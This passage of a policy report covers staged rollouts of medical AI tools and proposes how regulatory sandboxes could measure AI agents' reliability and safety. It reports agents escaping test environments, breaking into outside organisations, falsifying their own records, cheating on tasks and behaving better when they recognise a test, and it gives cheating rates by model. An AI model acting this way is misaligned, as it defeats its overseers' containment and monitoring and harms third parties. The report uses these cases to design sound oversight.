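An accurate tool can also fail to help because people don't use it. Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* describes a study of more than 1,000 patients in which an AI stethoscope detected 91% of heart failure cases and correctly cleared 80% of people without it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the device and 109 to continue as usual. Together, the practices had more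 than 1.5 million registered patients.

After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of those without it, with a 95% range of 0.86 to 1.02. They had recorded 12,725 examinations with it, fewer than one for every 50 registered patients. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use fell over time in some practices because the device added steps and did not fit well with electronic records.

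Doctors found nearly twice as many new heart failure cases among patients they examined with the device as among those they didn't. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between practices, because doctors may have used the device on patients they were already worried about. For a health service deciding whether to buy thousands of these stethoscopes, what happened when practices received them in the randomised trial matters more than what the accuracy study showed they could detect.

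Two other studies of breast screening had better results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered about 460,000 women at 12 German sites. After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI, so the groups were not random. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the reported benefit depends on whether the adjustment properly corrected for those choices.

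Reassurance from the AI may also have affected how carefully radiologists read scans in the German study. They typically spent 16 seconds on a scan the AI had labelled normal and 30 seconds on one it had not classified. Among scans the AI classified as normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 when using the AI and 23 when working without it. Less careful reading could explain the gap, but these rates come from only 45 cancers. Radiologists using the AI also recalled slightly more of the women in this group, which suggests they were not simply accepting its label.

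Sweden's MASAI trial directly tested reducing human review. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in the AI group the software decided whether each scan needed one reader or two, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that early results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work.

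The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group, according to HealthDay (2026). That difference, roughly 82 women against 93, is too small to prove that AI reduced missed cancers, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI screening was no worse. MASAI therefore gives good evidence that this reduction in review was safe. Utah's plan for prescription renewals has no comparable group of patients whose doctors keep checking every renewal.

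### Expanding in stages

The simplest way to limit the damage from a wrong prediction is to expand in stages and decide beforehand which results will stop the expansion. Penda did part of this when it audited an early version of AI Consult before giving a newer one to half its clinicians.

A stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose a regulator will accept one failure in 1,000 decisions. If it paused a system after any failure in its first 1,000 decisions, it would pause a system that fails at exactly that rate about 63% of the time. The table shows a more tolerant rule.

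| Decisions checked in the stage | Pause if failures reach | Chance of a pause if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 1% | 26% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 1% | 70% | Nearly 100% |

The first stage will probably catch a system that is five times as bad as the regulator allows, but it will usually miss one that is twice as bad as allowed. The regulator will probably not pause that second system until the third stage. This delay is reasonable if the failures are minor. If they could kill someone, the regulator could add a rule that a single failure stops the expansion until investigators have explained it.

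These chances depend on how many decisions someone checks. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and reviewers check a 5% sample, they would need six months to check 3,000, and the system would make 60,000 decisions in that time. Each stage also has to last long enough for slow harms, such as kidney damage, to appear.

Setting the rule in advance matters because a company that has just recorded eight failures will have plausible reasons to discount two of them. It may be right about both, but if it doesn't also look for reasons to discount successes, the count will favour the product.

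### Giving sites random start dates

A staged rollout is more informative if a lottery decides which sites go first. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually receives the tool. Twelve clinics might join in four groups of three, with a new group starting every three months.

This prevents the best-prepared clinics from all going first, and it provides a comparison at every step except the last. Suppose 2% of treatments fail in autumn, before any clinic has the tool. In winter, 3% fail at the first clinics to use it. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the tool had caused harm. If 3% also failed at the clinics still waiting, a bad flu season would be a better explanation.

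Companies and clinics may find random start dates easier to accept than a trial in which half the sites never get the product. Randomising whole clinics also reduces the risk that clinicians with the tool will influence colleagues without it, which was possible in both Kenyan studies. However, the design works poorly with very few sites, as does a lottery for sandbox places. The analysis must allow for changes over time, since later clinics may receive an improved version or learn from the first group's mistakes.

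### Testing again after an update

A developer can run an updated AI system silently alongside the old version before switching. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study instead switched to the new sepsis model first and kept the old one running in the background. This gave a direct comparison on the same patients, but a serious fault in the new model could have affected care before the comparison revealed it.

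For simple decisions, such a comparison can take little expert time. Suppose two versions of a prescription system handle the same 10,000 requests and disagree on 150. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so experts need to review only the 150 disagreements to learn which version made fewer errors. If the new version was wrong in 60 of them and the old one in 90, the update reduced the total number of errors by 30. The experts should still look at the 60 individually, since one new fatal error could outweigh many small corrections. The method also can't find mistakes that both versions make, so some ordinary sampling has to continue.

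AI tools should also be retested after important changes such as a new scanner, a new group of patients or a cut in human review. The results help patients only if hospitals act on them. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the better version of its sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

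## What a sandbox for more capable AI agents would need to measure

Most products in the trials so far do one job at a time, such as drafting a note or renewing a prescription. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, using software or other tools, and each action changes the situation for the next. A trial that counted only finished tasks would miss much of what can go wrong along the way.

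### How an agent differs from a fixed tool

An agent that manages a customer's household bills might read emails, log in to accounts, compare tariffs, fill in forms and send payments. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing the whole task without a failure is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, each step in effect succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the task succeeds about 90% of the time. Failures may also cluster. If the agent makes no mistakes in nine tasks out of ten but fails at 10% of the steps in the tenth, its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of its tasks. A regulator therefore can't calculate an agent's task completion rate from its success rate per step, and has to measure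 both.

An agent also needs access to accounts and software, so its mistakes can move money or delete files. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that testers should assess each deployment, meaning a particular version of the model with its tools, permissions and surrounding software. A model with read-only access to test data poses a different risk from the same model with credentials for live accounts.

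Agents can work for a long time without supervision. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models could succeed about half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Nobody is likely to watch every step of such a task. Agents may also deal with other agents, such as a shop's sales agent, and developers often replace the underlying models. Either can change how an agent behaves even if its instructions stay the same.

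### Two threats to the test itself

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would record violations in 1% of runs, a fifth of the rate in ordinary use.

There is evidence that agents take account of how testers will judge them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that looked for ways to alter the records of their own work during a cybersecurity test. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. A record of good behaviour may therefore partly reflect what an agent expects the tester to check, though this case doesn't show how the agents would have behaved outside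 a test.

Testers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by making simulated tasks more realistic and slipping unannounced test cases into live work. They can also report separately on runs where the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, though an agent may recognise one without saying so. If the violation rate is much higher in live work than in announced tests, the regulator should rely on the live figure.

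Agents have also left the environments meant to contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during testing, and Anthropic said that its models had broken into three other organisations, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study that incident. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of these agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

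In August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revealed further escapes on the same day (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during the British evaluation.

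In December, a Reuters story in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), by Cyprus's news agency ΚΥΠΕ, said that Anthropic and OpenAI could face EU investigations over the summer's incidents. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The European Commission had not found either company in breach of the law.

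None of these tests took place in a regulatory sandbox, but a sandbox that relied on similar barriers could fail in the same way.

### Nine measures

The table lists nine measures that would cover these differences between agents and simpler tools.

| Measure | Unit | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outcomes | Number per 1,000 tasks and per 1,000 actions of each type, with upper bounds | Define "severe" beforehand, check account records and follow up with users |
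| Consistency | Share of tasks that succeed on all five of five runs | Repeat each task from the same starting point, then reword it |
| Actions beyond permission | Attempted and completed actions per 1,000 tasks | Compare the agent's actions with a written list of what it may do |
| Cheating | Share of runs | Review the full record of each run with software, and have people check a sample |
| Recovery and reversibility | Share of failures fully reversed, with the time and cost | Interrupt tasks and break tools on purpose |
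| Supervision | Share of planted errors that supervisors catch | Insert wrong proposals and block them before they take effect |
| Containment | Attempts to leave and actual exits per 1,000 runs; minutes until staff notice and stop them | Have outside specialists test the barriers, and keep independent network records |
| Effects among agents | Extra failures per 1,000 tasks when agents work together; number of agents that one fault reaches | Run the same tasks with agents alone and in groups |
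| Change after updates | Difference in each of the other measures between versions | Run both versions on the same private tasks |

### Severe outcomes

Suppose an agent completes 2,000 tasks of 100 actions each without a severe outcome. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of severe outcomes is 0.15% per task, or 0.0015% per action. The per-action figure looks more reassuring, but the per-task figure is the safer guide because actions within a task depend on one another. At a rate of 0.15%, a million tasks could produce 1,500 severe outcomes.

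Counting by action is more useful if testers count each type of action separately. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, largely by how easily someone can reverse them. Reading a record has no side effects, staff can correct an internal note, and a completed payment can't be reversed. If only 4,000 of the 200,000 actions in the example moved money, the upper bound for those actions would be 0.075%, 50 times the figure for all actions.

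An average score can also hide rare disasters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score rule violations by severity but leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They point out that averaging would obscure the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A sandbox should likewise set a separate limit for severe outcomes, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset them.

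Public incident collections can help regulators decide what to count, but they can't provide a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user reports, of which an automated classifier rated 3.4% severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed without a complaint, whereas a sandbox can record those tasks too.

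### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next day. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran each task five times with each of 15 models. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, while four successes and one failure give 0.36.

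A sandbox would need to measure how consistently an agent performs when it repeats the same task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Their average success rates are the same, but the first is easier to manage because staff can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. The sandbox would also need to report the success rate alongside the consistency score, because an agent that always fails would be perfectly consistent.

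Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency among the 15 models, which companies had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models generally handled broken tools well but varied in how well they handled reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". In simulated customer service, their most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which should concern anyone testing payments.

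That part of the study used only 26 tasks, after the researchers excluded 24 because of errors in the benchmark. Companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what a payments agent would do now. A sandbox could reuse the method by running an agent several times on each of the sandbox's own tasks.

### Actions beyond permission

An agent may complete its task by doing something nobody allowed, such as opening a file it didn't need or changing its own access rights. Testers need to count attempts at such actions that the software blocked as well as those that succeeded, as in adversarial testing.

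METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which agents overreached and showed some deception. In five cases, an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but an agent that had erased the evidence would have been less likely to appear in the catalogue.

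Agents in the Hugging Face investigation successfully tried out techniques for falsifying parts of their own records. A sandbox should therefore not rely on an agent's records, but store its logs where the agent cannot change them and compare them with records from other systems. For payments, the bank's ledger is better evidence than the agent's statement that it has paid.

### Cheating on tasks

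AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A payments agent might mark a bill as paid without paying it, and a regulator that looked only at completed tasks would count this cheating as success.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

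| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are large enough to affect which model a firm chooses. Smaller differences mean less, since *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for its public tests itself. None of these rates would carry over directly to a payments trial, because an agent's opportunities to cheat depend on the task.

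The amount of cheating auditors find also depends on how hard they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits of AI cybersecurity tests that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. In a new study of 22 models, auditors found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The models and methods differed, so this doesn't prove that the earlier auditors missed most of the cheating. In the new study, models passed 41.5% of the tests, but only 26.1% without cheating.

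Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The strictest instructions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

AISI used a language model to review complete runs and label individual actions. It treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its software detected, but warns that the software could have missed others. A sandbox could estimate how many cases the software missed by having people check a random sample of the runs it cleared.

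### Recovery and planted errors

Some failures matter much less if someone can undo them. Testers can find out whether a failure can be undone by cutting the agent's connection halfway through a task and recording the state it leaves behind. If the connection fails just after a payment, the agent needs to check whether the money has gone before trying again, or it may pay twice. The results should separate errors the agent corrected from those staff had to correct, and include the cost of errors nobody could reverse.

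Stopping an agent isn't always safe. An agent that halts after cancelling a customer's old insurance but before buying the new policy leaves the customer uninsured. A sandbox should therefore measure how long it takes to return the customer to a safe position, which may be much longer than the shutdown takes.

Where supervisors approve an agent's actions, Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how long the supervisors take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting errors among the agent's real proposals. They would classify an agent as more autonomous than its official settings indicate if its supervisors accept almost everything automatically.

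Planted errors become more important as agents improve. If an agent makes one wrong proposal in 1,000 and a supervisor checks 50 a day, the supervisor will see a real error about once every 20 working days. That is too rare to measure the supervisor's attention or maintain it. Planting one error a day would give 60 chances to measure it over 12 weeks. Some planted errors need to be subtle, since a supervisor who spots a £10,000 payment for a phone bill may still overlook a changed digit in an account number.

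### Containment and groups of agents

A sandbox should test containment before it gives an agent difficult tasks or valuable access. Outside specialists can check the barriers first, and testers can then run the agent without access to real accounts. Counting the agent's attempts to escape gives an earlier warning than counting successful escapes, which may be rare. A clean result for one model is weak evidence that a more capable one will be contained.

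The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, so a sandbox also needs to measure how quickly staff notice an agent's exit and how quickly they can stop every copy of it. Staff could rehearse both with harmless simulated exits.

The same incident shows why testing agents one at a time is not enough. According to METR, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Hsu and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, although no single agent has permission to do the whole job.

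Testers could give one agent in a group a false instruction or a bad example and count how many others follow it. According to a Newsroom America headline about a recent preprint, 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. The headline isn't enough to judge the experiment by, but this kind of comparison is useful because it separates the effect of the bad example from an agent's usual behaviour.

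Agents that can message one another are not independent cases. A trial that puts a thousand of them in one group gets only one observation of whether a bad idea spreads, so it needs many separate groups.

### Change after updates

An AI model's behaviour can change greatly between versions with similar names. On Gray Swan's cheating test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to Faisal. A firm could only know about this improvement by testing both versions. Hsu and colleagues would also require at least some retesting when an agent gets new tools or wider access, or when a firm weakens its controls.

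Frequent updates limit what a firm can prove about any one version. If an agent handles 500 tasks a week and its developer replaces the model every six weeks, no version will complete more than 3,000 tasks. Even with no failures, the firm could not rule out a failure rate below 0.1% from that version's record alone. It would need to keep each version in use longer or show that earlier results still applied. The tasks it uses to compare versions should stay private, as Gray Swan's do, so that developers don't train new models on them.

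### An illustrative plan for a payments agent

In this hypothetical plan, a firm wants to offer an agent that pays household bills. The firm defines a severe failure as a payment to the wrong account, or for more than the customer authorised, that nobody recovers within a day. In simulations and shadow tests, it counts any payment the agent proposes that would have led to such a failure.

| Stage | Exposure | Stop if | Evidence needed to continue |
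|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated accounts | 30,000 ordinary payments; 3,000 with broken tools or hostile messages; 300 separate runs with groups of ten agents | The agent leaves the test environment or causes a severe failure in an ordinary payment | No severe failures in ordinary payments (upper bound 0.01%); no fault spreads in the group runs (1%); a published success rate for attacks |
| 2. Shadow test | 10,000 real bills from 1,000 consenting customers, who pay them as usual | The agent proposes a payment that would be a severe failure | No such proposals (0.03%); experts have reviewed every difference between the agent's proposals and customers' payments |
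| 3. Capped live payments | 3,000 payments of up to £20 for 300 customers, only to companies they have paid before; staff approve each one | The agent proposes a severe failure or gets round a limit | No severe proposals before staff correct them (0.1%); staff catch at least 57 of 60 planted errors |
| 4. Expansion | 30,000 payments of up to £100 for 3,000 customers, who start on random dates; staff check 10% afterwards | Any severe failure occurs | No severe failures (0.01%); no more late or wrong payments than among customers still waiting to start |

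After a failure in stage 1, the firm would fix the fault and restart the count. It would have to publish every restart, because a system that fails once in 10,000 payments has about a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but a 14% chance of passing within three attempts if the fixes make no difference.

For the tests with hostile messages, the firm could use the three measures from *AgentDojo*, a benchmark for such attacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists them as how useful the agent is normally, how useful it is under attack, and how often an attack achieves its aim. All three are necessary because an agent that refused every payment would resist attacks perfectly but fail to make legitimate payments.

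Testers learn less from shadow-testing an agent than from shadow-testing a tool that makes a single decision. If the agent proposes phoning the electricity company and the customer pays online instead, nobody finds out what the agent would have done after the call. The shadow test can therefore be used to check proposed payments well, but testers have to check long sequences of actions in the simulations, and later in live use.

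The caps in stage 3 limit the total loss to £60,000, even if every payment goes wrong. The firm could set that amount aside for refunds before the trial starts. But if a fault depended on the customer's bank, the trial might provide only 300 independent observations, and up to 1% of customers could have the fault.

A limit on each payment is not enough in the last stage, because an agent could repeat the same mistake thousands of times in a few minutes. The bank's software should also limit the total all the agents can send in an hour, and staff should be able to stop all the agents at once. Staff check only a tenth of payments, so the firm would have to search bank records for severe failures and ask every customer to confirm their payments.

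The strict stopping rule would sometimes pause a good system. If the true rate were one severe failure in 100,000 payments, the chance of a pause during stage 4 would be about 26%. At one in 10,000, it would be about 95%. The risk of pausing a good system seems acceptable, because a pause would delay the firm, while a severe failure could leave a customer without rent money.

Before expanding further, the firm would need to compare the upper bound from stage 4 with how often people and existing payment systems make the same mistakes. After any major update, the agent would have to repeat the simulated tests and then go through a shorter capped trial.

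The firm and regulator would also have to settle who pays for mistakes before stage 3. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says that Britain's rules on confirming a customer's identity were written for payments started by a person. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says that payment companies must generally refund unauthorised transactions, but that the rules were not written for an agent that had permission to shop and bought the wrong thing.

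### What the FCA's payment tests measure

The FCA has included payments by AI agents in two of its schemes. The second AI Live Testing group is testing them with help on risk management and live monitoring. The FCA doesn't say in its announcement whether the tests count unauthorised payments, repeated errors, recovered money or anything else on the list of nine measures. The evaluation due in early 2027 will be the first good opportunity to find out.

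The second round of the Supercharged Sandbox, which runs from July to December 2026, also focuses on these payments. One participant, TrueLayer, is testing how agents can securely start and complete bank payments for consumers, according to *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments* (Russell, 2026). Charltons Quantum's *United Kingdom* reports that Anthropic gives the participants access to its Claude models. The first round provided synthetic financial data, according to Aveni, a participant. If the second does the same, its results will belong in the first stage of the plan above. They could show that an agent follows its payment limits, but not how real customers and criminals respond to it.

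### Whether live trials are the right way to learn

Supporters of supervised live trials can argue that no simulation contains every confusing bill, unusual customer or outdated bank website. A small trial exposes those problems while a firm can still compensate everyone affected. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into normal use. Hsu and colleagues argue that if a serious incident happens before regulators have a shared way to assess agents, the response will probably be crude and hold back useful products.

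The opposing argument is that some failures are too serious to learn from by letting them happen. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) objects to testing how far an AI will go in breaking the law by giving it the chance, and points out that this summer's incidents affected companies that had never agreed to take part. A customer in a payments trial can read the terms, accept a £20 limit and get a refund, but Hugging Face, one of those companies, had no such choice.

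The two sides disagree more about agents whose failures have no natural limit than about capped payments. Counting clean results works poorly for extremely rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through use alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error. A trial of an agent that could shut down a power grid would have the same problem, and its first failure might be the disaster the trial was meant to prevent.

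A live trial is the wrong way to find out whether such agents fail severely. A regulator would do better to study what the agent can do in an isolated environment, test each barrier separately and withhold the access that would make a disaster possible. Isolated tests still carry risk. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be offline. Testers therefore need good evidence of containment before they assess dangerous abilities, and should start with weaker models and no route to outside systems.

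The law on harm to outsiders is also unsettled. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the EU's AI Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, which Hugging Face serves. The official's view better fits the purpose of a testing exemption, since an escaped agent endangers people outside the test. While the dispute continues, a regulator running a sandbox could require participants to report every escape immediately, notify anyone affected and accept liability for damage outside the trial.
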